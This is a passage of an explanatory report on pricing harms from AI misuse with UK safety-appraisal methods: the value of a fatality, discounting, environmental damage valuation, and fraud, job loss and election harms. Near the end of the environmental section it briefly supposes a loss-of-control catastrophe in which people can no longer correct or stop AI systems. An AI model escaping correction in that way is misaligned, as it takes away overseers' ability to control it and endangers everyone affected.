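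### Has a new study replaced the survey?

No new official survey has replaced the one from the 1990s. HSE brought together a group of government bodies to consider the problem. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (HSE, 2020) examined whether large-scale new research was needed and feasible. The group was particularly concerned about the value of a life year. In a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Department for Transport said that a cross-government consortium was keeping the VPF under review and developing plans to act on the study.

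*Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* sets out a method for deriving the values of a life, a life year and a QALY together, so that departments using different measures would make consistent decisions. For now, British analysts can use the HSE figure, which is based on old evidence and adjusted to recent prices.

### Can anyone put a price on a life?

Some critics reject putting a money value on deaths and injuries at all. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that life, health and nature are not commodities, and that converting them into money hides moral choices inside a technical calculation. They also object to the claim that analysts price only risks and never lives, because even if the risk to each person is small beforehand, the safeguard is meant to prevent the deaths that occur when the risk comes true.

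Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw American regulation under President Obama, defends the practice in *Valuing Life* (2014). Governments cannot afford to remove every risk, so they must decide how much to spend on small reductions. Any such decision implies a price, even if nobody writes it down. The chemical company that refuses to buy a £100,000 relief system leaves in place a 1 in 4,000 chance of 20 deaths, or 0.005 expected deaths. Leaving injuries aside, it has decided that preventing a death is not worth £20 million. An AI developer makes the same kind of decision when it ends safety testing instead of continuing for another month.

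Sunstein is right that a price is unavoidable, but willingness to pay may not be the right one, particularly for third parties. Asking what people would pay to avoid a risk treats safety as something they have to buy. If a stranger has a right not to be endangered by a company's product, the natural question is how much compensation they would accept for bearing the risk. People usually give much larger figures for this than for what they would pay. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, a review by a transport research body, mentions that better surveys might close this gap.

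Asking how much compensation people would accept for a risk seems closer to the moral position of a stranger harmed by AI misuse. This question is also harder to use, because some people would refuse any sum, and a single refusal makes the average infinite. ALARP deals with this indirectly, through a disproportion factor that makes the company spend more than the victims would have paid and a tolerability limit that rules out some risks whatever the cost of avoiding them. A developer who uses the VPF without these two protections is using the part of the British system that Ackerman and Heinzerling have most reason to dislike.

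### Is a death in a disaster worse?

There is only weak evidence that the public puts a higher money value on each death when many people die at once. Many people expect a higher value because one epidemic that kills 10,000 people seems worse than 10,000 separate fatal accidents. But in a 1995 study of safety on the London Underground, where a single accident can kill many passengers, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found little or no sign that people would pay more per life to prevent large accidents merely because they are large.

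In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the wider literature on how people view one large accident compared with many small ones that kill the same total number of people. They found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophe than for it. They also explain how such an aversion can conflict with fairness. Suppose there are two patients, and either exactly one will die or a coin toss will decide whether both die or neither does. The expected number of deaths is one in each case. Someone averse to catastrophe prefers the first case because it rules out a double death, while someone who wants the patients to share a fate prefers the second.

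Many of these studies used hypothetical accidents with death tolls far below those in the worst AI scenarios, so they can't show how people would feel about losing a tenth of a country's population. Large disasters also do damage that small accidents don't. An epidemic, for example, can fill the hospitals, so that people with heart attacks die because no bed is free. The estimate should count those extra deaths as deaths, at the ordinary price, and list the damage to the economy separately.

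A multiplier on the VPF would make these effects hard to tell apart. It could also count the scale of the disaster twice, because HSE already expects duty-holders to consider the severity of major accidents when deciding what counts as gross disproportion. The better default is therefore to use the same VPF for each death, however many people die together. Whether adding up deaths this way still makes sense if all of humanity dies is a separate problem.

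### Dread and lack of consent

People do seem willing to pay more to prevent some kinds of death. In the draft HSE checklist that UKOPA preserved, the value of preventing a death doubles from £1.25 million to £2.5 million if the cause is cancer. HSE explained in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that it thought people would pay such a premium only for cancer.

Jones-Lee and Loomes found no premium for scale, but their respondents valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more highly than preventing one on the roads. Respondents disliked the lack of control and the thought of being trapped below ground. A 2002 study by Chilton and colleagues compared rail accidents and fires with road accidents and found values much closer together. The size of the premium therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask about it.

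AI misuse has many of the features that worry people. HM Treasury's 2005 guidance lists signs of public concern, including an unfamiliar risk, expert disagreement about its causes, and harm that falls unfairly. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would have all three. But under the guidance, officials assess public concern separately from the expert estimate of the risk, because they may need to respond to concern in other ways, such as by involving the public or giving them better information.

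A dread premium could reflect two real harms, suffering before death and public fear. People who die of cancer or a slow, painful infection may suffer for a long time first, and an analyst can price that suffering using QALYs. People may also fear an attack that never happens, but a safeguard they have never heard of will do little to reduce that fear. Adding a premium to every death would still credit the safeguard with relieving it.

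Lack of consent is a stronger reason to protect people, and HSE already accounts for it by setting a stricter tolerability limit for the public. If an AI developer applies no such limit, it has more reason to add a premium. Otherwise it should keep the ordinary VPF in the main estimate and repeat the calculation with double the value, as HSE did for cancer. If the safeguard passes the test only with the doubled value, the decision depends on dread, and the developer should say so.

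### Victims in poorer countries

Willingness to pay depends on income, so the usual method gives lower values in poorer countries. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* updates earlier work that provided figures for different groups of countries. Analysts who lack a local survey often take a figure from a rich country and adjust it for income:

$$\text{VPF}_{\text{abroad}} = \text{VPF}_{\text{UK}} \times \left(\frac{\text{income abroad}}{\text{income in UK}}\right)^e$$

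The exponent $e$ describes how fast willingness to pay rises with income. If $e$ is 1 and incomes in another country are a twentieth of British ones, HSE's £2,264,000 becomes £113,200 there. A safeguard would then have to save 20 people in that country to be worth as much as one that saves a single person in Britain.

In 1995, a chapter by climate economists in a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in rich countries at least ten times as highly as deaths in poor ones. Delegates from developing countries objected strongly.

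Using lower figures for poorer countries is defensible when the same people pay for a safeguard and benefit from it. Sunstein has pointed out that if a poor country adopts the American value for its own regulations, its citizens may have to pay for more safety than they want, and so have less to spend on food or schools. But when an AI developer adds a safeguard, the company pays, and people abroad are protected without giving up anything. Using the lower figure in that case doesn't respect those people's priorities, and it makes endangering poor people cheaper for the company than endangering rich ones.

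British practice avoids this problem within Britain by using the same VPF for a banker and a cleaner. Treasury guidance also lets analysts give extra weight to benefits for people on low incomes. Coverdale gives the formula for the weight, which is the reference income divided by the person's income, raised to the power of 1.25. For someone with a twentieth of the reference income, the weight is about 42. If an analyst applied it to the £113,200 above, the death would be valued at about £4.8 million, more than twice the original British figure. The Treasury did not design the weights for this use, and its *Green Book* (2026) defines social value as value to UK residents, so it offers no ready-made price for foreign victims. Still, the £113,200 figure is low because the calculation treats a pound as equally valuable to rich and poor, which the Treasury does not always do.

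A single value for everyone is easier to defend. A British developer can use HSE's figure worldwide, and an American developer that normally uses $14.2 million at home should use that worldwide too.

### Harm that comes later

A safeguard often costs money now and prevents harm later, so analysts put both on the same footing by discounting. At an annual rate $r$, an amount $A$ due in $t$ years has a present value of

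$$\frac{A}{(1+r)^t}$$

HSE tells inspectors to expect a discount rate of 3.5% for costs and an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits. The rate for benefits is lower because HSE assumed that the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) would grow by about 2% a year above inflation, since people will pay more to avoid a risk as they become richer. Subtracting that growth from 3.5% leaves 1.5%.

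Suppose a company must spend £2.5 million in 20 years' time on a measure that will prevent one expected death that year, and the death is valued at today's VPF of £2.5 million. The cost has a present value of £1.26 million and the benefit £1.86 million, so the benefit is nearly 50% larger than the cost before any disproportion factor is applied.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended a single discount rate of 3%, with growth in the value of health included in the benefits themselves. The government lowered the Treasury's main rate from 3.5% to 3% in autumn 2026, and the University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full. According to Coverdale, the guidance of 28 October also withdrew the separate 1.5% rate for health. HSE's ALARP guidance, last updated in 2023, still has the old rates of 3.5% and 1.5%.

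An analyst could easily get this wrong by applying the new 3% to a VPF that stays fixed:

| Treatment of a death prevented in 20 years, priced at £2.5 million today | Present value |
|---|---|
| HSE's effective rate of 1.5% | £1.86 million |
| 3%, with the VPF growing 2% a year | £2.06 million |
| 3%, with the VPF growing 1.5% a year | £1.86 million |
| 3%, with the VPF fixed (a mistake) | £1.38 million |

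Freeman and Groom consider growth of about 2% an acceptable default for now, but they recommend assuming income growth of only 1.5%. If the VPF grows at 1.5%, the new method gives almost exactly the same answer as the old one. The mistake in the last row removes a quarter of the benefit.

Freeman and Groom also proposed a special rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance, meaning projects whose benefits are greatest when society is in severe trouble. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks, which closely resemble safeguards against AI misuse. With the VPF growing at 2%, preventing a death in 20 years would then count for slightly more than preventing one today. But under the new guidance, as Coverdale quotes it, practitioners "should not use different discount rates for different types of proposals". A developer could show the lower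 rate as a variation but could not present it as standard British practice.

For a model that stays in service for three years, the choice between discount rates of 1.5% and 3.5% changes the value of a death prevented in the final year by only about 6%. The choice matters more if the developer publishes the weights, because people may misuse them for decades. UKOPA's draft checklist warned against using discounting over more than 50 years to reject a measure, and Coverdale reports that the Treasury now stops at 125 years.

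## Putting a money value on environmental damage

HSE publishes a price for a death, but much of the other harm that AI might do has no such price because it falls on things that many people share and nobody buys or sells. Safety engineers have long had the same problem with damage to rivers and marshes, and their methods for valuing it are the closest ALARP practice comes to pricing AI's external costs.

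British chemical sites with major accident hazards must prevent serious harm to the environment as well as to people. The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance for the inspectors who enforce this, applies the gross disproportion test to both kinds of harm, with a disproportion factor between 1 and 10. It values preventing a death at about £1.8 million, but says there are "no commonly agreed values" for a major accident to the environment.

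Industry, unions and regulators jointly wrote a more detailed guideline, CDOIF's *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments*. It sorts accidents into four classes, A to D, by how badly and for how long they harm, for example, a river or a wood. It lists costs for the analyst to estimate, from digging out soil to restocking fish, and excludes the operator's own business losses, but it gives no price either. Nicholls, Ritchie and Russell (2019), in *What is the Value of the Environment?*, call this missing price the biggest challenge in an environmental cost-benefit analysis.

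The Energy Institute, a professional body, then commissioned a search for a money value for environmental damage. Salado, Fenn and O'Reilly (2021), in *Economic value (or series of values)*, reviewed databases of past accidents and concluded that these differ too much to yield a reliable value. The Energy Institute's slides about the project, *Guidance on Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describe this work as the first of three planned phases, of which only the third would produce guidance on values. In the meantime, analysts have had to choose among several imperfect methods.

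### The clean-up bill

The most common method is to estimate what it would cost to clean up. In 2005 about 650 tonnes of kerosene leaked from a tank at Milford Haven in Wales and reached the groundwater, and the clean-up cost more than £3 million. The COMAH Competent Authority uses that bill to show how much an operator should spend on lining a similar tank. Without a liner, the chance of a large leak is 1 in 10,000 a year. With one, the chance of the fuel reaching the groundwater falls to 1 in a million. The tank and liner will last 50 years, and the disproportion factor is 10 because the risk is close to the tolerability limit:

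$$£3{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000099 \times 50 \times 10 = £148{,}500$$

Smaller leaks add £4,455. The risk of fuel seeping under a nearby control room and exploding, killing five people, adds £12,825. Groundwater therefore makes up more than 90% of the justified spending, and nearly all of that is based on a single past bill.

Costs vary from site to site. Nicholls and colleagues compared the Milford Haven spill with a 2007 spill of jet fuel (essentially kerosene) at Heathrow Airport. Both spills contaminated groundwater, which clean-up crews pumped out.

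| Spill | Volume | Clean-up cost (2018 prices) | Cost per cubic metre | Estimate using the other site's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow, 2007 | 139 m³ | £1,260,000 | £9,065 | £789,000 |
| Milford Haven, 2005 | 777 m³ | £4,410,000 | £5,676 | £7,043,000 |

Applying the Milford Haven rate to Heathrow would give a figure 37% too low, and applying the Heathrow rate to Milford Haven would give one 60% too high. Larger spills tend to cost less per cubic metre, and the ground under the two sites is different. Nicholls and colleagues worry that such errors could lead an operator to reject a measure that the law requires. That is possible, but the errors are small for an ALARP test, in which the disproportion factor can vary tenfold and engineers often estimate accident frequencies only to the nearest power of ten.

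Heathrow and Milford Haven are also unusually similar. A pipeline in North Dakota spilled 3,800 cubic metres of crude oil onto farmland in 2013. The clean-up took five years and cost £69.2 million, or about £18,200 per cubic metre.

Davy (2018), in *ICAM do more*, looked for a pattern in the European Union's database of major accidents. Only 57 records gave a figure for clean-up and related costs, with a mean of £1.8 million and a median of under £500,000. Eight of the accidents had enough detail to compare cost with environmental severity, and their clean-up costs ranged from £31,000 to £6.3 million. Davy left out an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse that killed 31 people and destroyed £1.8 billion of property, because it would have distorted the averages. Leaving it out makes sense when describing a typical accident, but it would be a serious mistake when estimating an expected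 loss, because one enormous accident can cost more than all the others together. AI developers are worried about that kind of accident.

Even an accurate clean-up bill leaves out the harm done before nature recovers. Reedbeds and saltmarshes may take 10 to 100 years to restore, and ancient woodland 200 to 2,000. Some habitats, including saltmarshes, are best left to recover without help. The clean-up bill for an oiled marsh could therefore be close to zero, although people and wildlife lose the use of it for decades.

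American officials often deal with these lost years by requiring the polluter to create extra habitat. Suppose a spill destroys 10 hectares of marsh, which recover steadily over ten years. The public loses about 50 hectare-years of marsh. Ignoring discounting, two hectares of new marsh that last 25 years would make up for this loss, so the polluter pays for two hectares. Economists call this method habitat equivalency analysis. It doesn't require a money value for the marsh, but it works only if someone can build a replacement.

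### Fines, claims and lost visitors

CDOIF's checklist also includes environmental fines, but these are a poor measure of harm because a court in England sets a fine according to the company's culpability and turnover as well as the damage. Milford Haven's spill was more than five times the size of Heathrow's but drew a smaller fine, £42,600 against £50,400. Nicholls and colleagues point out that a company with a good record could expect a lower fine and might therefore justify spending less on prevention. Salado and colleagues recommend leaving out fines and legal fees altogether. They are right, because the damage pollution does to a river doesn't depend on the polluter's turnover.

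Compensation claims reflect the harm more directly. After a pesticide spill in 2012 killed thousands of fish along 30 miles of the River Nene, cockle fishermen downstream said they had lost more than £11,000 each. Such claims leave out people who cannot prove a loss or whose loss was not financial.

Adding up claims can also overstate the harm, because some customers go elsewhere. When the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven in 1996, the estimated loss to tourism was between £44 million and £83 million in 2018 prices. The Wales Tourism Board later found that tourism across the region had hardly changed, although one water sports company lost half its turnover that year. Similarly, if an AI-assisted cyberattack closed one online shop and its customers bought from another, much of the first shop's loss would be the second shop's gain.

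Economists can estimate the value of a trip to visitors from the time and money they spend getting there. A 2004 oil spill in the Delaware River affected an estimated 41,709 trips, with a loss of about £1.1 million, or £27 a trip. This method works for anglers and canoeists, but it gives no value to a stretch of coast that nobody visits.

### A price per tonne of oil

Shipping regulators have come closest to a standard price. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that makes shipping rules, weighs the costs and benefits of new rules in a process called formal safety assessment. According to the IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment*, the process was partly a response to the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. For pollution, analysts divide the cost of a measure by the tonnes of oil it would keep out of the sea. Researchers have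 proposed accepting measures that cost up to $80,000 per tonne. They also supported an "assurance factor" of 1.5, which favours prevention much as a disproportion factor does.

The cost per tonne of oil spilled varies too much for a single price to fit well. The *Sea Empress* spilled 72,000 tonnes of crude oil, and the COMAH Competent Authority lists the total cost as $60 million, or about $830 a tonne. The *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989, spilled 38,000 tonnes, and the clean-up alone cost between $1 billion and $2 billion, or at least $26,000 a tonne.

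The IMO's guidelines therefore offer a curve fitted to past spills. In 2009 dollars, the cost of a spill of $V$ tonnes is

$$67{,}275 \times V^{0.5893}$$

Under the formula, a one-tonne spill costs $67,275 and a 100-tonne spill costs about $1 million, or $10,000 a tonne. For a spill the size of the *Exxon Valdez*, the formula gives about $34 million, less than a twentieth of the actual clean-up cost. Analysts may use a different formula if they can support it with data, and they would need one for the largest spills.

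In *The Financial Cost of Oil Spills*, Wadsworth and Stovin-Bradford (2024) explain that records from the international compensation funds over-represent expensive spills, because the funds often pay only when claims exceed the shipowner's liability. The records also omit spills in American and Chinese waters. An analyst pricing AI harms should expect similar gaps, since companies that suffer cyberattacks also have reasons to report some losses and hide others.

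### Asking people what nature is worth

Someone in Ohio may be upset by an oil spill in Alaska even if they never intend to go there. Economists call the value people place on a somewhere they don't use non-use value. It includes wanting future generations to have the place and being glad that it exists. You can't tell from market prices what people would pay for this, so economists ask them.

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the state of Alaska hired a team led by the economist Richard Carson, which interviewed 1,043 people across the United States. Interviewers described the damage and a plan for escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. They asked whether people would vote for the plan if it cost their household a particular one-off sum. The sum varied between people, which let the team estimate that the median household would pay $31. Multiplying this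 by about 90 million households gave $2.8 billion. Exxon settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million, so no court ruled on the estimate.

Economists surveyed households again after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Richard Bishop and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2017 that the average household would pay $153 to prevent a similar spill, or $17.2 billion for the whole country. By then BP had agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, but officials had based their claim on the cost of restoration, not on the survey.

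These totals depend heavily on which households are counted. At $31 each, Alaska's roughly 190,000 households would have been willing to pay about $6 million, compared with $2.8 billion for the whole country. Alaskans might well have offered more than other Americans, but not nearly enough to close that gap. An AI developer that surveyed people about a worldwide harm would have to decide whether to multiply the amount per household by the number of households in one country or in the whole world.

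### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The most famous objection to these surveys comes from a 1993 Exxon-funded study by William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked people how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds with nets to keep migrating birds from drowning. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

| Birds saved each year | Average offer per household | Offer per bird |
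|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

People offered only 10% more on average to save a hundred times as many birds. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. Beattie and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked British people about risks of death. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that people who answer such questions are paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, so the number of birds would hardly affect how much they offer.

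Survey economists replied that the bird study was poorly designed. The researchers recruited people in shopping centres and had them fill in a questionnaire alone. The questionnaire also described all three numbers as small percentages of the bird population, so people who thought in percentages had little reason to offer more for the larger numbers. In 1997 Carson reviewed studies that had tested for scope and found that in most of them people offered more money for a larger benefit. The *Deepwater Horizon* survey also passed such a test. People who read the full list of injuries to wildlife offered $153, while those who read a shorter list offered $136.

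In 1993, an expert panel advising the American government, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, concluded that careful surveys could be reliable enough to give courts a starting point for assessing damages. It recommended interviewing people in person and reminding them of their budgets. But Desvousges and two colleagues argued in 2012 that the usual test is too easy to pass, because a survey passes if offers rise at all, even if they don't rise enough.

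Both sides have a point. People may reasonably value the first 2,000 birds more than the next 2,000, so the amount they offer need not rise in proportion to the number of birds, but it is hard to believe that the other 198,000 are worth only $8. A good survey is therefore more useful for pricing one carefully described event than for calculating a price per bird or per tonne. An ALARP calculation can use the price of a single event because it multiplies the loss from a particular accident by the change in its probability. The estimate becomes unreliable when an analyst divides $2.8 billion by 38,000 tonnes and applies the result, about $74,000 a tonne, to a spill ten times as large.

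### Borrowing a value from somewhere else

A good survey is expensive, so analysts often take a value from an earlier study of a similar place, which economists call benefit transfer. Salado and colleagues assembled a table of such values for British sites, including £19,604 per hectare per year for the sea, £20,200 per kilometre per year for rivers and £3,536 per hectare per year for groundwater that nobody drinks. They could not give a figure for particular species or for historic buildings, whose values varied too widely.

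Some of the results are odd. A hectare of scarce habitat is valued at £5.91 a year, about an eighth of the £49 for a hectare of ordinary countryside. The figures come from different studies that measured different benefits. Salado and colleagues warn that some of their figures are probably underestimates, but an analyst who copied the table without adjusting it would have a reason to protect ordinary countryside before scarce habitat.

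The method also produced values for preventing two invented oil spills at the same site, £486,000 for the smaller and £3.75 million for the larger. These figures required assumptions about how much land and water each spill would damage and for how long, because CDOIF's classes are too broad to determine either.

Davy considered basing the values on the value of preventing a death instead. CDOIF calls a class A accident intolerable at a frequency of 1 in 100 per year. Davy extends HSE's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 people to smaller accidents, and gets the same frequency for one that kills one person. Class B matches an accident that kills 10 people, class C one that kills 100 and class D one that kills 1,000. At £2 million per death, preventing an accident would be worth £2 million for class A, £20 million for class B, £200 million for class C and £2 billion for class D. Davy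 warns that these values could be far too high and have no connection with the actual damage.

The choice of valuation method can decide whether a company has to make a safety improvement. In one of Davy's examples, a fictional site could spend £25,000 on improving the wall around its kerosene tanks, which would nearly eliminate a 7 in a million yearly chance of a class C spill. Davy values preventing the spill at £2 million. Over 25 years and with a disproportion factor of 5, that value justifies spending about £1,700, so the company would not have to make the improvement. The £200 million value would justify spending about £173,000, so the company would have to make it.

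Rough values are still useful for comparing measures at the same site. *ALARPing risk reduction measures* (Davy, Turner and Craig, 2019) describes how EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, assessed spills of fuel and chemicals there. At one station, a team cut 46 possible improvements to 12 for closer study. The best measure for fuel oil was a £50,000 alarm to detect oil in the drains. Its benefits justified spending up to £124,000, so the team could have overvalued the environment by a factor of two and still chosen to install it.

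### Adding up a whole nuclear accident

A large nuclear accident would harm people's health, close businesses and contaminate farmland. COCO-2, a model published by Britain's Health Protection Agency in 2008, adds up the costs of such an accident outside the site. Analysts first use another program to simulate where the wind would carry the radioactive material and what doses people would receive. From this they work out which areas the authorities would evacuate, which food they would ban and how long the restrictions would last.

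COCO-2 then puts a cost on lost production, lost tourism, the loss of homes and land, decontamination and damage to health. It also includes losses to businesses outside the evacuated area that lose customers or suppliers inside it, which it estimates using official statistics on how much each industry buys from the others.

COCO-2 has to avoid counting the same loss twice. Suppose an evacuated dairy normally sells £10 million of cheese a year and spends £4 million of that on milk from farms outside the area. If the farms cannot sell the milk to anyone else, the total loss is £10 million: £6 million that the dairy would have added and £4 million for the farms. Adding the farms' £4 million to the dairy's full sales would give £14 million, which counts the milk twice. The model also assumes that displaced workers and businesses eventually find other work, so it counts lost production only for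 a limited time.

COCO-2 does not price political consequences, such as a government's decision to close undamaged reactors elsewhere. These can be very expensive, as they were for Japan after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

An analyst could adapt this approach to a cyberattack on a power grid by replacing the evacuated area with the area that loses electricity. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge did something similar for a hypothetical attack that cut off power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. They estimated the cost to the economy at between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. The economic part of the method carries over fairly well, but the simulation of the release does not, because a radioactive cloud follows the weather, while an attacker chooses targets and changes plans when defenders respond.

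### What these methods need

To price a harm that has no market, an analyst needs to know what conditions were like beforehand, so CDOIF's costing checklist begins with the ecological state of the area before the accident. The analyst also needs a unit of damage to count, such as a hectare or a fishing trip, and past cases that show what each unit costs. It must also be possible to restore or replace what was lost, because otherwise there is no cost of doing so to measure. A survey can sometimes substitute for past cases or restoration, but only if the researchers can describe the harm clearly enough for people to value it.

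A cyberattack on a hospital meets most of these conditions. The hospital knows how many patients it normally treats, it can count cancelled operations and hours without computers, and there are plenty of past cases. The British government estimated that the 2017 WannaCry attack cost the National Health Service £92 million, mostly for restoring and improving computer systems afterwards. That figure has the same weakness as an oil clean-up bill, because it leaves out the harm to patients whose treatment was delayed. An analyst can add that harm using HSE's prices for deaths and the value of a QALY. AI might make such attacks more frequent or widespread, but this would mostly change the number of units, not the price of each.

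An engineered pandemic meets fewer of these conditions. Governments have good records of normal death rates and economic output, and deaths and lost working days are easy to count. But the past cases are natural pandemics, which are a reasonable guide to the cost of closing schools but a poor guide to how far a pathogen designed to spread might go. Deaths, unlike economic damage, can't be reversed, so the analyst would have to use the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) for most of the harm.

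A developer cannot recall published weights, so it would spend little on cleaning up after their misuse, as happens with an oiled saltmarsh. Clean-up costs would therefore understate the harm, and the developer would have to estimate the later attacks and price each one.

Damage to trust and livelihoods is harder to separate from changes that would have happened anyway, and there is no agreed unit for measuring trust.

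Loss of control fits these methods worst. Analysts can describe the world beforehand, but they have no past catastrophe to learn from, and restoration may be impossible because the people who would carry it out can no longer correct or stop the AI systems. A survey could still ask what people would pay to prevent such a catastrophe, but if they answered as respondents did about the birds, they would offer almost the same amount to prevent one a hundred times as bad.

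## Putting a money value on harm to society

Unlike an oil spill, which damages a marsh that someone can measure, much of the societal harm that people fear from AI involves no deaths or damaged land. A model might help criminals empty bank accounts, put translators out of work, fill an election campaign with fake recordings or let a small group take control of a government. Economists can price stolen money fairly well, but they have no agreed way to put a money value on the damage when someone manipulates an election.

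### What falls inside ALARP

ALARP does not cover the loss of savings or a job, or a disinformation campaign that injures nobody. Such harms enter the calculation only when they make someone ill or injured. For example, if fake medical advice persuades parents not to vaccinate their children, the resulting measles cases count as harm to health. Depression after a scam might count too.

A developer who wants to count the rest needs a wider test. Under the UK government's *Green Book*, officials count everything that affects the wellbeing of UK residents, including prosperity, justice and security. That definition would cover all the harms in the table below. The Green Book has no disproportion factor, but a developer could combine its definition with ALARP's disproportion factor.

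| Harm | Inside ALARP's remit? | What an analyst can price |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and cyberattacks | Only resulting deaths, injuries and illness | Most of the financial loss |
| Lost livelihoods | Only resulting illness | Time out of work and the unhappiness it causes, but not the whole lost wage |
| Eroded trust | Only resulting illness or injury | Some consequences, such as extra identity checks |
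| Manipulated public opinion | Only resulting violence or illness | Very little |
| Concentrated power | Only resulting violence or illness | The economic cost of a monopoly, but not lost political freedom |

### Fraud and cyberattacks

In April 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put 2024 losses from online crime at $16.6 billion by adding up what victims had reported in 859,532 complaints. The total therefore leaves out victims who were too embarrassed to complain or didn't know where to, and it relies on victims to state their own losses.

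For a single large attack, analysts usually build a model instead. Hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month in the autumn of 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyberattacks by severity, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The Centre started with the cars the company could not build, then added the losses to suppliers and dealers, much as COCO-2 does for a nuclear accident. Neither this estimate nor the FBI's shows how much of the loss came from AI.

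Under the Green Book, officials should treat the proceeds of fraud as if they had left UK society. If a scammer takes £10,000 from a pensioner, the full £10,000 therefore counts as a loss, and officials then add wider costs, such as police and court time. Economists would normally call the theft a transfer and let the scammer's gain cancel the pensioner's loss, which would make the cost to society zero. Giving the criminal's gain no weight is a moral judgement, but one that few people would dispute.

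### Lost livelihoods

Job losses also involve transfers, but here the people who gain have done nothing wrong. Suppose a translator earns £30,000 a year until clients switch to software that costs £1,000. The clients save £29,000. What society gains or loses depends on what the translator does next (all the figures are invented):

| Change over one year | Translator finds a £25,000 job at once | Translator is out of work all year |
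|---|---|---|
| Clients' savings | +£29,000 | +£29,000 |
| Translator's income | −£5,000 | −£30,000 |
| Unhappiness from being unemployed | £0 | −£6,500 |
| Total | +£24,000 | −£7,500 |

Counting the whole £30,000 wage as the harm would be wrong in both cases, because most of it has moved to the clients. The translator still loses the wage, and officials have to show separately who ends up worse off.

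Officials normally assume that anyone who fills a new job has left another one, so a project creates no extra employment overall. Applying the same reasoning to job losses would put every translator in the middle column. That might be reasonable when one factory closes, but it is much less reasonable if AI takes over work in many occupations at once and the displaced workers all apply for the same vacancies.

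### Pricing a change in life satisfaction

The £6,500 for unhappiness comes from a method called wellbeing valuation. British statisticians ask about 300,000 people a year how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers compare, for example, people who have lost a job with similar people who have not. Unemployed people are less satisfied even after researchers account for their lower income.

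The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) values one point of life satisfaction, for one person for one year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. In the example above, unemployment lowers the translator's satisfaction by half a point for a year, a loss valued at £6,500. The *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* explains that the bottom of the range is roughly consistent with the official price of a QALY, and that the top comes from research on what people would pay to be more satisfied.

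In one real case from the guidance, researchers matched survey answers to the water company Anglian Water's records of flooding and found that people whose homes had flooded with sewage were about half a point less satisfied for six months. The guidance values this at £145,220 per home. Half a point each for six months would come to only about £6,600 for a couple, so the published figure depends heavily on further adjustments, for which the guidance refers readers to the original study. When other researchers asked customers what they would pay to reduce the risk of such a flood, the answers implied a value of £101,500.

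The method suits flooding because floods affect only some homes, so the others can serve as a comparison. Fake news reaches nearly everyone, which leaves no unaffected group. If it lowered the life satisfaction of 55 million British adults by a hundredth of a point, the harm would be £7.15 billion a year at £13,000 a point. The official survey could only just detect a change that small, and nobody could tell whether AI or something else, such as food prices, had caused it. The UK government also advises against using the method for changes that have not yet happened in any form, which excludes many of the scenarios that worry AI developers.

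British statisticians measure trust as part of 25 indicators of how well people are connected, but the wellbeing guidance gives no price for it. Officials are still looking for more such values. Contracts Finder (2026), the government's procurement site, lists a £75,300 contract to price a set of "social and community benefits" by the end of March 2026. When an MP asked in June whether the Treasury would update the wellbeing guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced no new version, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

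### Asking people what they would pay

Willingness-to-pay surveys can cover harms that have not happened yet. For example, in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff (2026)*, participants said how much they would pay for a label identifying AI systems that would not leak their data. People who used the AI offered an average of 17.7 coins in the experiment's currency, while those who did not use it offered 13.6. The label could earn a user at most 15 coins, so users were apparently paying to avoid something besides a financial loss.

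An election affects everyone, unlike a label, which protects the person who buys it. Suppose a survey found that British households would pay an average of £20 each to prevent a wave of fake recordings before a general election. The total for 28 million households would be £560 million. But supporters of the party that the fakes helped might offer nothing, and rich households could offer more than poor ones. The value placed on an honest election would then depend on which party the fakes helped and how much money the other side had.

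Concentrated power is also hard to value in money, except where it takes the form of a monopoly. Suppose a company with no competitors left raises its monthly price from £10 to £15 and loses 20 of its 100 subscribers. The other 80 pay £400 a month more between them, which is a transfer to the company. The loss to society is the value the 20 leavers no longer get, minus what it would have cost to serve them, perhaps £50 a month in total. There is no equivalent calculation for a company that can intimidate a government.

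### The TikTok and Instagram experiment

Honest survey answers can add up to a misleading total if each person considers only their own choice. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023.

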